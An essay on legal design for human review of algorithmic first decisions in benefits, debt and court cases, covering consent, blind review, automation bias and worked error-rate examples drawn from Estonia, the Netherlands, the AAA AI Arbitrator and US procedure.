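# Human Review of Adverse Algorithmic Decisions in Legal Settings: Consent, Blind Review and Automation Bias

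## The process and the terms needed to follow it

Human review of adverse algorithmic decisions is a safeguard for people whose cases a computer program decides first. Courts, tribunals and public agencies increasingly let such programs make or propose decisions about benefits, debts, visas and liberty, and any program will get some cases wrong. In one version of the safeguard, the person agrees that an algorithm may decide first. Every result that goes against the person passes to a human official or judge, who decides without seeing the algorithm's answer. The agency keeps the number of reviews low enough for its reviewers to do them properly.

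An imaginary claim for housing benefit shows how the process works. A man who has lost his job asks his city for help with the rent. On the online form, he can choose to have an algorithm decide by the next day or wait some weeks for an official. He chooses the algorithm. The program finds a large March deposit in his bank statements, treats it as regular income and refuses the claim. But the deposit was a one-off redundancy payment, which the city's rules exclude from income. The city's system sends every refusal to an official before it becomes final, so he does not have to appeal. The official's file contains his form, his bank statements and a letter from his former employer, but nothing about the program's decision. She reads the letter, excludes the deposit from his income and grants the benefit.

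The program's refusal was the *first decision*, the result an algorithm reaches before any human has judged the case. It was also an *adverse outcome*, a decision that denies a person something or imposes a burden, such as a refusal, a debt or detention. A *favourable outcome* gives people what they sought or spares them the burden. The official was the *reviewer*, which means any judge, tribunal member or official who decides a case again after the first decision. Her answer differed from the algorithm's, so it was an *override*, even though she did not know she was overriding anything. The *routing rule* determines which first decisions go to a reviewer, and this city's rule sends only refusals.

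These terms fit a claim against an agency better than a dispute between two private parties. When a landlord sues a tenant, any result is adverse to one of them, so a rule requiring human review of adverse results would cover every case unless the law specifies which party the rule protects.

The official carried out *blind review*, meaning that she did not know what the algorithm had decided. Blinding is easy to undo, because if the city sends her only refusals, she can infer the algorithm's decision in every case. The city can counter this by mixing in *decoy cases*, which are claims the algorithm granted. *Decide-first review* is a looser arrangement in which the reviewer records a decision, then sees the algorithm's answer and may reconsider. Both kinds of review guard against *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated answer instead of checking the evidence oneself. A reviewer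 who sees the answer may also show *selective adherence*, which means following algorithmic advice mainly when it fits what one already believes, including stereotypes. For example, an official who distrusts young men might check the program's refusals of pensioners more carefully than its refusals of young men.

### Two kinds of error

The man with the redundancy payment suffered a *wrongful refusal*, an adverse outcome for someone who should have had a favourable one. The term also covers a wrongly imposed debt or detention. The opposite mistake is a *wrongful grant*, a favourable outcome for someone who should have had an adverse one. The process reviews only adverse outcomes, so if the program had overlooked a second salary and granted a claim it should have refused, no reviewer would have opened the file.

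Suppose that 10,000 people apply, of whom 7,000 deserve a favourable outcome and 3,000 an adverse one. The algorithm wrongly refuses 10% of the first group and rightly refuses 80% of the second. These figures are hypothetical and chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Algorithm grants | Algorithm refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve a favourable outcome | 6,300 | 700 (wrongful refusals) | 7,000 |
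| Deserve an adverse outcome | 600 (wrongful grants) | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,900 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

The routing rule sends 3,100 files to reviewers. Of these, 700 (about 23%) contain a mistake that a good reviewer would correct, and 2,400 are refusals that a good reviewer would repeat. The 600 wrongful grants are among the 6,900 favourable results, which nobody reviews.

This algorithm decides 87% of claims correctly. A program that granted every claim would be right 70% of the time but would make 3,000 wrongful grants, so the percentage alone doesn't show what kinds of errors a program makes. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, gives a starker example. If fewer than 5% of arrestees reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time.

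The two errors also trade off against each other. A predictive model typically produces a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which a claim is refused. If the city lowers that threshold from a 50% estimated chance of ineligibility to 30%, wrongful grants fall and wrongful refusals rise. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider the choice of threshold a normative question, not an empirical one. Data can show how many wrongful refusals the city makes for each wrongful grant it prevents, but not how many it should accept.

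All of this assumes that each claim has a right answer. Claims to a rule-bound entitlement usually do, because the income limit and household size are definite, and an expert with the full file and enough time could identify the mistaken refusals. But even rules that look mechanical leave gaps. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, gives the example of programmers who had to automate the enforcement of speed limits in New York. They had to decide whether to count one mile an hour over the limit as a violation, and whether a car that speeds past two cameras in a minute should get one ticket or two, even though the statute may not specify either.

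Bail is harder because a judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and then decide how much risk is tolerable. Later events can show whether the prediction was right, though only for released defendants, since nobody learns what a detained person would have done. They can't show whether the judge accepted the right amount of risk. If a judge releases ten people who each carry a 10% risk and one of them reoffends, the outcome fits the forecast, and releasing that person was not necessarily wrong. Sentencing also involves deterrence and retribution, and retribution is not a prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that researchers can at least count missed court dates and new offences, whereas the legal correctness of an opinion or the right size of a damages award is intrinsically hard to measure. The terms "wrongful refusal" and "wrongful grant" therefore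 apply only loosely to bail and sentencing, and an error rate for a bail algorithm normally means an error rate for its predictions.

### Deciding, advising and sorting

The housing algorithm *decides*, meaning that its answer takes effect unless a human steps in. Latvia's courts have an algorithm of this sort. According to the Saeima's *Rulings on certain simple debt recovery cases to be automated* (2026), a notice from the Latvian parliament, the law in force since 1 July 2026 lets courts rule automatically on simple debts of up to €15,000, without a judge assessing each case. Debtors have 30 days to object, up from 14, and the court can correct automated errors on its own initiative or when a party asks.

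Other algorithms *advise*. In the United States, judges who decide on release before trial may receive a risk score from an instrument such as COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment, but the judges still make the decision. Still others *sort* cases by assigning them to a queue, a specialist or a level of scrutiny, without deciding the merits. A sorting error causes harm indirectly, for instance by sending a complicated claim to officials who spend five minutes on each file.

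Real systems mix these roles. Crootof distinguishes an AI that assists a judge, like a permanent law clerk, from a tiered system in which AI handles low-level cases and a human hears the appeals. She adds that a court could combine the two by giving the human on appeal an AI assistant. The four-part process is a tiered system, except that a refusal triggers review without an appeal and the reviewer gets no advice from the algorithm that decided first. Because the routing rule acts on the first decision, the algorithm that makes that decision also determines which cases go to human review.

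In data protection law, a *solely automated decision* is one made with no meaningful human involvement. A decision can meet this definition even when the system is described as advisory, if the official signs whatever output it gives.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi built a small model for risk scores that also helps with the question of why a second decision, made by a human, should be any better than the first. The outcome to be predicted is $Y$. The algorithm's prediction is $\widehat{Y}_M = f(X)$, where $X$ is the recorded information, such as age, charges and criminal history. The human's prediction is $\widehat{Y}_H = g(X, U, \varepsilon)$, where $U$ is relevant facts missing from the records and $\varepsilon$ is noise, such as fatigue, a defendant's demeanour and vivid details that predict little. The functions $f$ and $g$ describe how the machine and the human turn information into a prediction.

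In the housing claim, $X$ is the bank statement and $U$ is the employer's letter, assuming the program ignored letters. The reviewer did better because $U$ was decisive and $\varepsilon$ happened to be small. It might have been larger if the reviewer had been tired and had forty files left. Under this model, the reviewer's advantage also seems to depend on how much the algorithm can read. Once a program reads the whole file, including the letter, little is left in $U$, and the reviewer has to improve on the program's decision by reasoning better from the same papers or by gathering new facts, for example by telephoning the employer.

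### Where the idea came from

The legal right to something other than a purely automated decision dates back to a French data protection law of 1978. Very few countries copied it until the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. Article 15, reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affected them and was based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate them, for example their creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. One exception allowed automated decisions about contracts if they satisfied the person's request or if suitable measures protected the person's interests. A lender could therefore grant a loan by computer alone, but needed a safeguard before refusing one the same way. The four-part process uses the same distinction between favourable and unfavourable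 decisions as a routing rule.

American lawyers approached the problem through due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the state takes something from a person. Danielle Citron's article *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined how that guarantee could survive as agencies automated their work. Much of this scholarship concerned agencies. The best-known proposal involving a court appeared to come from Estonia.

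In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that an Estonian team was designing an AI to judge small claims. Crootof opens with Wired's account, in which the system would take claims of €7,000 or less, starting with contract disputes, analyse the documents that the parties uploaded and reach an initial decision, which a party could appeal to a human judge. The Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* went further, stating that the Estonian Ministry of Justice had already developed and piloted the software. The ministry, in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), called the Wired article misleading and denied that the public sector had ever had such a project "or even an ambition". It did plan to automate the order for payment, a simple procedure for collecting debts.

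That procedure is real, and it resembles the rumour. Härmand (2023), an Estonian judge, writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* that Estonia has used a semi-automatic version since 2006. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* describes the steps. A creditor files a claim of up to €8,000 online, briefly describing the facts and the evidence they could produce, but attaches no documents. The court sends the debtor a proposal for payment. The debtor has 15 days to object, or 30 if the proposal went abroad, and need not give reasons. An objection moves the dispute to ordinary proceedings, unless the creditor has asked for the matter to end there. If the debtor neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order that the creditor can enforce at once. Since 31 May 2014, the Code of Civil Procedure, published in English by the state gazette Riigi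 Teataja, has allowed the information system to make that order by itself, unsigned, where it can verify the legal conditions automatically. In *Procedural statistics for district, administrative and circuit courts in 2025*, Luha counts 31,120 payment order matters that year, alongside 37,538 civil matters.

In Estonia's expedited payment order procedure, a human reviews the claim only if the debtor asks. Someone who misses the letter or does not understand it gets an adverse outcome without a judge weighing the merits, and can then appeal only on narrow grounds, such as faulty service or a claim that is evidently unfounded. *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, from ERR News, reports that the courts agreed to stop using the procedure for consumer credit claims for the time being. Courts have a duty to check whether the lender lent responsibly, but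 the procedure gives them no means of comparing the facts with the evidence. Härmand, who heads the civil division of one of the courts, told the broadcaster that "we're just creating more debtors". Checking for responsible lending requires judgment, even in claims that had looked like the simplest in the system, with a sum owed and a date missed.

The two sides also enter the procedure on unequal terms, because the creditor chooses it and the debtor learns of it when the proposal arrives. The court tells both that the case is on an expedited track, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) points out that the official description does not expressly inform them that the initial decision is semi-automated.

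## Asking people to consent to an algorithmic first decision

The man in the housing claim ticked a box on a form to have an algorithm decide first. In Estonia's payment order procedure, the creditor chooses for both sides. Consent is supposed to ensure that people knowingly accept the risk of a machine's error. Whether the man's tick achieved this depends on what he knew at the time and what would have happened if he had declined.

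### What makes consent valid

To consent meaningfully, a person needs to know what the program does and how often it is wrong. They also need a human alternative that is no slower or more expensive, the freedom to change their mind, and an assurance that refusing will not count against them.

Error rates are probably the hardest of these to supply. If he thinks he qualifies, he wants to know how often the program refuses people who do (10% of the time in the earlier example), and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't help him much with that. He would also want the officials' own rate of wrongful refusals, because 10% is a reason to prefer an official only if officials do better. A city that has never had two officials decide the same claims separately may not know the officials' rate.

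The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects in three situations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists them as express consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. An agency that relies on consent must still let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and challenge the result.

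The consent exception, Article 22(2)(c), requires *explicit* consent, an express statement such as a signature under a sentence that describes the automated decision. The regulation's recitals rule out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity even for ordinary consent. Under Article 7, people can withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it, but withdrawal doesn't undo what the agency has already lawfully done, so a claimant who has been refused still needs a review to overturn the refusal. The regulation also entitles people to meaningful information about the system's logic and likely consequences, but it doesn't mention error rates.

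Consent is also an unreliable basis where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, according to Recital 43, which gives public authorities as its main example. A borrower who dislikes one bank's software can try another bank, but the city has only one housing office, which controls both the money and the length of the queue. The recital leaves room for exceptions, and a city with a prompt human track might qualify. Still, legislation, as in Latvia, is a safer legal basis for an agency that wants to automate. Consent would then be an extra protection for the claimant, and the system's legality would not depend on it.

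### Consent in working systems

American federal courts have long asked litigants for a comparable consent, but to a different human judge rather than a machine. Magistrate judges lack the life tenure of district judges, so they can try a civil case to judgment only if the parties agree. Section 636(c) of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires the clerk to tell the parties about this option when the case begins. If a judge raises it again later, the judge must also tell them that they may withhold consent "without adverse substantive consequences". The word "substantive" seems to leave room for a procedural disadvantage, such as a later trial date. Each court must have procedures to ensure that consent is voluntary, and the loser can appeal directly to the court of appeals. A party who wants to withdraw consent must show "extraordinary circumstances".

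Even this careful statute allows consent to be inferred from conduct. In *Roell v. Withrow* (2003), a prisoner suing medical staff had agreed to a magistrate judge, but the staff had not, and the district judge referred the case without waiting for their answer. The staff went through the trial and won. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that they had consented by their conduct, because they knew they could refuse and took part anyway. That reasoning doesn't apply to a debtor who never opens the letter.

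The closest match to an algorithmic first decision is in arbitration, where parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides "consent to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision". A human arbitrator then approves, edits or rewrites the draft award. This review covers every case and is not blind. The AI Arbitrator also selects the human who will review its draft, but a party can object on grounds such as bias and get a replacement.

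A respondent has ten business days to agree. If the respondent refuses, and the parties' contract already provides for arbitration by the association, the case moves to the association's ordinary process and the claimant gets the $2,500 filing cost back. Once both parties have agreed, the case leaves the platform only if both want it to, if a third party is involved, or if the association decides that the case doesn't fit.

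The American Arbitration Association (AAA) discloses more about its AI arbitrator's speed than about its accuracy. *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* explains that the system learned from real construction awards and that parties will not see its draft. *Practical Exposure to AI*, a presentation by AAA staff member Didia (2026), describes tests against completed cases, with "human parity" as the benchmark. The benchmark is sensible, but neither document gives the result of the comparison. A builder deciding whether to agree would want to know how often the draft matched the real award, and whether the mismatches tended to favour builders or their clients. The association's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises cost savings of 35–45% and a 20–25% faster resolution. In October 2025 the association was already quoting much the same figures from early testing, and according to the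 law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the system had still not produced an award by March 2026.

A South African dispute from 1999 partly shows how much such an agreement can authorise. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls drafting an award as a trainee for the arbitrator Peter Reynolds. The losing company discovered this from Reynolds's fee note and argued that he had delegated his decision to a clerk. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed that the assistant would do substantive work, which could include writing a first draft under the arbitrator's direction. But the court also held that, whatever the parties agree about assistance, the arbitrator must exercise his own judgment on the issues.

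Milo thinks that informed parties can agree to give AI a larger role because arbitration rests on consent. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026), an article about English construction disputes, accepts a good deal of party freedom but holds that the parties cannot waive human responsibility for the result or the courts' power to supervise the process. The two disagree about what makes an award binding. If only the contract does, the parties can presumably choose any method they like, even a coin toss. Meliniotis replies that the winner will ask a court to enforce the award, and the state has its own reasons to care how it was reached.

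The South African test is also difficult to apply to a machine's draft. Milo reports that the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award after citations to invented cases suggested that he had handed the decision to an AI tool. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone would detect overreliance without such obvious mistakes. Parties before the AI Arbitrator would struggle to detect it because they never see the draft and so cannot compare it with the award.

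Article 5 of *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), issued by China's Supreme People's Court, lets all users choose whether to use judicial AI assistance and stop at any time, but it does not expressly let a litigant stop a judge from using it. The court does not define "users", and the right concerns a user's own dealings with a tool, so a litigant could presumably decline a court chatbot and a judge could decline a suggested draft. The article also forbids AI to replace the judge, however far the technology advances, so there is no algorithmic first decision to refuse. Elsewhere, the document encourages courts to sort simple cases from complex ones automatically, without mentioning the parties' agreement. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government classifies the document as guidance and finds no dedicated Chinese legislation on AI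 in criminal proceedings.

### When silence counts as agreement

The Dutch arbitration service e-Court used a much weaker form of consent with tens of thousands of people. Netjes and Lodder (2019) report in *e-Court* that by January 2018, 94% of Dutch health insurers had put an e-Court clause in their standard terms. Health insurance is compulsory under Dutch law. Customers who fell behind on payments received a letter announcing the arbitration and giving them one month to choose a state court instead. Those who did nothing lost that choice and then had from Monday morning to Friday afternoon to contest the debt online. If they still did nothing, software awarded the claim unless it looked clearly unlawful or unfounded. The award went out in the name of a human arbitrator, who made only random checks.

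Only 12% of defendants responded to the claim. For most of the others, silence was treated as accepting the insurer's terms, choosing arbitration over the courts, and failing to defend. The last two could both result from leaving a single envelope unopened.

Dutch judges were inconsistent about whether silence counted as consent to arbitration. In 2011 a court refused to treat silence as agreement where the contract had never mentioned arbitration, because "inaction is simply not equal to implied acceptance". A year later it accepted an arbitration clause that a company had added to its terms, because the customer had been notified and had not objected. In January 2018, after a critical report by debt counsellors and an outcry in the press, the courts stopped enforcing e-Court's awards until the Supreme Court could rule, and e-Court suspended its work.

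Netjes and Lodder defend the scheme, most convincingly by comparing it with Dutch district courts, which also award undefended debt claims almost automatically. The courts give about a week's notice, while e-Court gave a month. They also check claims at random, whereas e-Court's software screened every claim for oddities such as very old or very large debts. Netjes and Lodder conclude that the clause was a valid waiver under European human rights law. Yet they also call silence too weak a basis for waiving such an important right, and want e-Court to obtain explicit consent if it resumes. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a scheme in which 88% of people never reply could not have obtained explicit consent from most of them.

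They also report that only five people in 33,000 procedures complained of not understanding the process. This is weak evidence that people understood it, since someone who didn't grasp what the letter meant was unlikely to write in about it. In *The robot judge of e-Court*, an account of a public debate in Amsterdam, de Ruiter (2018) notes that the insurers' claims almost always succeeded. That doesn't settle much either, because claims would succeed that often if nearly all the debts were genuine or if nobody was checking them.

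### When the wait for a human is the penalty

A person can give explicit, well-informed consent without having a real choice. If the housing claimant faces eviction in two weeks and the wait for the official is six weeks, he will choose the algorithm whatever its error rate.

The condition that the human track must not be slower would, taken literally, rule out most useful algorithms, because their main attraction is speed. A more workable condition is that the human track must not become slower than it was before the city introduced the algorithm. If officials took six weeks then and still take six weeks, claimants have gained an option. If the wait grows to ten weeks because the city moved officials to other work, anyone who declines the algorithm is penalized with an extra month's wait. The city may not intend this. As more people choose the algorithm, managers see less need for officials,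 the queue lengthens, and still more people choose the algorithm. The city could then easily conclude that people prefer the algorithm when they are only avoiding the longer wait.

A city that relies on consent should set a maximum wait for claimants who choose a human first decision, and publish the actual waits for both groups. If the same officials also review the algorithm's refusals, the city has to decide whose files go first. Claimants refused by the algorithm will join the officials' queue within a day. If they go to the front, those who declined the algorithm will wait even longer. Ordering all files by the date of the original application avoids this.

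Price works in the same way. The arbitration association's 35–45% saving means that parties who refuse an algorithmic first decision pay more. Two construction firms with lawyers can decide for themselves whether refusing is worth the extra cost. A claimant who can't pay the rent doesn't have the same freedom, so a public agency should not charge extra for a human decision-maker.

### What a refusal reveals

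People who choose the algorithm will differ from people who don't, and this can harm those who decline. A fast decision should attract people with strong claims. In the earlier example, the program grants 90% of deserving claims overnight but only 20% of undeserving ones, so a deserving claimant has much more reason to expect quick approval.

There is also a pull in the other direction. Anyone the program refuses gets a second decision from an official, so the algorithmic track offers two chances of success. If the program grants a claim with probability $a$ and an official with probability $h$, and their errors are independent, the chance of success on the algorithmic track is

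$$a + (1-a)h,$$

compared with $h$ for an official alone. Suppose officials grant 90% of deserving claims and 10% of undeserving ones. A deserving claimant's chance rises from 90% to 99%. An undeserving claimant's rises from 10% to 28%, which is twice the gain in percentage points. People with weak claims therefore have a reason of their own to choose the algorithm, and the balance probably depends on how long the human queue is.

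If speed is the deciding factor, 80% of deserving claimants and 40% of undeserving ones might choose the algorithm. These percentages are again hypothetical.

| | Choose the algorithm | Choose an official | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserve a favourable outcome | 5,600 | 1,400 | 7,000 |
| Deserve an adverse outcome | 1,200 | 1,800 | 3,000 |
| Total | 6,800 | 3,200 | 10,000 |

Among all claimants, 70% deserve a favourable outcome, but among those who decline the algorithm, only 44% do (1,400 of 3,200). An official who has noticed this pattern and knows that a claimant declined has grounds for suspicion before opening the file. The suspicion falls equally on someone who declined because they worried about privacy, or because their crucial evidence was a letter that the program couldn't read.

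This effect can also reinforce itself. Once deserving claimants realise that declining looks bad, some will consent to the algorithmic decision instead. If half of the 1,400 do, the deserving share among the remaining decliners falls to 700 out of 2,500, or 28%, which gives the next claimant an even stronger reason to switch. Economists call this unravelling. By the end, claimants can still formally choose the human track, but doing so amounts to admitting that their claim is weak.

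The remedy is to keep the official from learning who declined the algorithm. American courts do something similar under Rule 73 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A judge may learn a party's answer about the magistrate judge only if all parties have consented, so a judge who keeps the case cannot tell who objected. The housing office would have to do more than remove the consent form from the file, because a separate pile of human-track claims would also reveal who declined. It could mix those claims with the refusals that come up for review. In this example, the program would refuse 1,520 of the 6,800 people who chose it, so the official would face a combined pile of 4,720 files and could not tell whether a given claimant had declined the algorithm or been refused by it. The human-track claims would then partly serve as decoy cases.

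Selection also distorts the information that future claimants receive. With these numbers, even a flawless decision-maker would grant 82% of claims on the algorithmic track and 44% on the human one. If a city published its success rates by track to be transparent, the algorithm would look far more generous than the officials simply because a larger share of the claims it received were valid.

### Disputes between two parties

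A landlord who wants an overnight ruling cannot consent on the tenant's behalf. Requiring both signatures, as the arbitration association and the federal courts do, solves this but gives each side a veto, and whichever side benefits from delay will use it. Quinn Emanuel attributes the AI Arbitrator's lack of awards in its first months partly to the need for mutual consent.

One-sided consent also leaves the willing party waiting on the other side. In the Fourth Circuit's *Malcolm Muhammad v. L. Fleming* (2022), a prisoner twice signed the form agreeing to a magistrate judge, and the defendants answered neither notice. Hempstead (2022) reports in *Fourth Circuit* that when he later wanted to withdraw, the court held that he needed no good cause because the defendants had not yet consented. The same rule seems right for algorithms. Until both sides agree, one party's consent is only an offer,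 and the person who made it should be able to take it back.

Another possibility is to let the result bind only the stronger party. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which uses human decision-makers, works this way. An ombudsman's final decision binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still sue. An insurer could agree in advance to accept an algorithm's rulings on the same terms. The customer would then see the decision before consenting to it, and wouldn't need to know the algorithm's error rates to decide whether to accept.

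The legislature can also decide that only one party needs to agree. The Dutch courts are trying this with a human "resolution judge" in an experiment that runs until the end of 2027. According to Rechtspraak's *Accessible procedure*, one party can bring the dispute alone, and the court then sends the other a letter, WhatsApp message or email inviting them to an informal hearing. For arrears with a health insurer, a municipal debt counsellor also attends to help arrange realistic repayments. e-Court handled much the same debts, but its authority came from a clause that few customers had read, while the resolution judge's authority comes from the state.

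### Opting out, and review on request

An agency could use the algorithm without asking for consent, unless people opt out beforehand. Or it could offer no choice at the start but let anyone who dislikes the result ask for a human to review it. England's online system for civil money claims takes the second approach for one narrow question. Meliniotis explains that when a defendant admits a debt but wants time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider.

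That arrangement suits its setting because the defendant has already engaged with the court, has admitted owing the money, and will notice every month if the instalment is too high. It would work less well for an unexplained benefit refusal. If the 700 wrongly refused claimants in the earlier example asked for review at the rate at which e-Court's defendants responded, only 84 would ask, and the other 616 mistakes would stand. The comparison is rough, since someone who has applied for a benefit is more engaged than someone avoiding a bill. But the people least able to deal with an official letter are likely to be overrepresented among those who never ask.

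An opt-out has the same weakness as e-Court's one-month window, but silence is less dangerous in the four-part process because every refusal goes to an official automatically. A claimant who ignores all the correspondence still gets a human decision before losing anything, whereas at e-Court no human had to examine the claim after someone stayed silent. Where automatic review works, the choice between opt-in and opt-out matters much less for accuracy. It still matters to people who object to a machine judging them at all and, where consent is the legal basis, it affects whether the scheme is lawful. For a city whose scheme is authorised by statute, a prominent opt-out that leads promptly to a human decision may well be better, because it doesn't require treating people who skipped the question as if they had answered it.

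### Whether a criminal defendant could agree

Plea bargaining suggests that a defendant could waive a human first decision, because defendants already waive much more. In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the US Supreme Court accepted guilty pleas entered to avoid a harsher penalty, provided they are voluntary, knowing and intelligent. The court tolerated severe pressure in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). A prosecutor offered Paul Hayes five years for forging a cheque worth $88.30 and threatened a charge carrying mandatory life imprisonment if he refused. Hayes refused, and the court upheld his life sentence.

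European human rights law is stricter. As Netjes and Lodder summarise it, a waiver must be free and unequivocal, come with safeguards proportionate to the right given up, and not conflict with an important public interest. In *Deweer v. Belgium* (1980), the European Court of Human Rights found that a butcher who paid a settlement under threat of having his shop closed had not freely waived his rights. The Court accepted a plea bargain in *Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia* (2014), but required that the defendant understand the consequences and agree voluntarily, and that a court review the bargain.

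The waiver in the four-part process looks modest compared with a guilty plea, in which the defendant gives up the trial and is convicted. A defendant who accepts an algorithmic first decision gives up nothing if the result is an acquittal, and otherwise goes before a judge who doesn't know what the algorithm decided.

A harder question is whether a defendant can give up the right to a human judge. Netjes and Lodder treat the right to an independent and impartial tribunal as one that nobody can waive. If a tribunal must be human, the defendant's consent makes no difference. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human"), collects support for that view, including a UN Special Rapporteur's position that an independent tribunal "requires access to a human judge". The European bar council goes further and opposes any delegation of a judge's decision-making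 power to AI. But "access" requires less than a human at every step, and Farooqui proposes that human judges make *or superintend* final decisions. Automatic review of every conviction by a human judge would arguably satisfy that proposal, but it is less clear that an acquittal no judge had seen would.

Acquittals also concern people other than the defendant. In *Singer v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a defendant has no right to replace the jury with a judge if the prosecutor or the court objects, so a defendant could hardly insist on an algorithm over the same objection. The U.S. Code also limits what magistrate judges can do according to the seriousness of the offence. They can sentence for petty offences without the defendant's consent and for the most serious class of misdemeanour only with it, but they cannot sentence for felonies. In criminal justice, EU law does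 not let a person's consent authorise a solely automated adverse decision. The 2016 directive on data protection in this area permits such decisions only where legislation authorises them and provides for human intervention.

The waiver would be most tempting and least free in pre-trial detention. Someone in a cell who can have an algorithm's decision tonight or a judge's on Thursday will choose the algorithm, and a court that applied *Deweer* seriously should doubt that consent. The court could fix this by guaranteeing a judge within hours to anyone who asks. But with a fixed number of judges, it could keep that promise only if most defendants chose the algorithm, so each defendant's freedom to choose would depend on how many others had waived their right to a judge.

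## Sending only adverse outcomes to a human

The city in the housing example sends only refusals to an official, mainly because a wrongful refusal usually hurts the claimant more than a wrongful grant hurts the city. Someone wrongly refused help with the rent may lose their home, while a mistaken payment costs each taxpayer almost nothing. The city can also ask for the money back, but it can't easily reverse an eviction.

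A human reviewer is also more likely to learn something new from a refusal than from an approval. The man with the redundancy payment had a letter that settled the question and every reason to produce it. A claimant whose second salary the program overlooked has no reason to mention it, so an official reviewing that approval would see much the same papers as the program did.

### How a fallible reviewer changes the errors

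The official in the housing example got the claim right, but real reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose she wrongly decides 15% of the claims that deserve a grant and 15% of those that deserve a refusal, her mistakes are independent of the program's, and her decision is final.

The program refused 700 deserving claimants. The reviewer grants 595 of their claims and refuses the other 105 again. She also reviews the 2,400 claims that the program rightly refused, and wrongly grants 360 of them. The program itself wrongly granted another 600 claims, which she never saw, so there are 960 wrongful grants in total.

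| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 700 | 600 | 1,300 |
| Official alone | 1,050 | 450 | 1,500 |
| Algorithm, then review of refusals | 105 | 960 | 1,065 |

A deserving claimant now loses only if the program and the official both make a mistake, so there are fewer wrongful refusals than either would produce alone. Wrongful grants are more common than with either alone, because a single mistake by the program or the official is enough to grant an undeserving claim. If the city sent the official all 10,000 files and made her decision final in each, the program's answers would no longer matter and there would be ten times as many wrongful refusals (second row of the table).

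In this example, review prevents 595 wrongful refusals and creates 360 wrongful grants. With a reviewer like this one, review reduces the total number of errors only if the share of refusals that are wrong is higher than her error rate. Here, 23% of the refusals are wrong and she errs 15% of the time, so the total falls.

A better program could reverse that. If it wrongly refused only 2% of deserving claimants, she would correct 119 mistakes and make 360 new ones. The review would then be justified only if the city considered a wrongful refusal about three times as bad as a wrongful grant. Many people would accept that ratio when the claimant's home is at stake. But as programs improve, the case for the routing rule depends more on that value judgment, or on finding better reviewers.

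### Mistakes that the algorithm and the reviewer share

Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a claim that confuses the program will often confuse the official as well. Let $a$ be the program's error rate among deserving claimants, $b$ the official's error rate in the same group, and $r$ the correlation between their errors. The chance that both get a claim wrong is

$$ab + r\sqrt{a(1-a)\,b(1-b)}.$$

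The first term is how often their errors would coincide by chance. The second adds the overlap due to correlation. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations, since an error that occurs with probability $a$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$.

With $a = 0.10$, $b = 0.15$ and an illustrative $r = 0.3$, the chance that the program and the official both wrongly refuse a deserving claim is $0.015 + 0.3 \times 0.107$, or about 0.047. About 330 of the 7,000 deserving claimants remain wrongly refused, three times as many as under independence. The official errs on 15% of deserving claims overall, but on 47% of those that the program got wrong. A city that tested her on ordinary claims would badly overestimate how many of the program's mistakes she would catch. She would catch none of them if the correlation were about 0.79, the highest that these error rates allow.

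If her errors on undeserving claims have the same correlation with the program's, she also makes fewer new mistakes, about 230 instead of 360, because the program has already granted many of the claims she would wrongly grant. The total is about 1,160 errors, still fewer than the program makes alone, but the wrongly refused claimants have lost more than a third of the benefit of review.

Some of the correlation comes from shared evidence. If the file had contained the bank statement but not the employer's letter, the official would probably have counted the redundancy payment as income too. Seeing the algorithm's answer can also contribute. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on a legal task in which people judged less accurately after seeing a wrong AI assessment than when they judged the case before seeing it. Blind review removes that influence,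 but it doesn't prevent errors caused by missing evidence.

### Reviewing every refusal, or only on appeal

The city could save its officials' time by having them review a decision only when the claimant complains. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, recommend putting humans "on appeal" in this way. Their main examples are medical, such as organ allocation, but they take the design from American appeal courts.

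They argue that appeals direct scarce expertise to contested cases and bring out facts that the algorithm lacks. A program that allocates kidneys may sensibly consider the distance between donor and recipient, yet a human might conclude that Hawaii's remoteness justifies an exception. Psychologists call such facts "broken-leg cues", after Paul Meehl's example of a professor who is statistically predicted to go to the cinema but has just broken a leg. Appeals also give people a chance to be heard. A reviewer who sees many appeals together may notice a defect that no single case reveals. For example, one hospital algorithm used past spending as a measure of medical need and so recommended too little care for Black patients.

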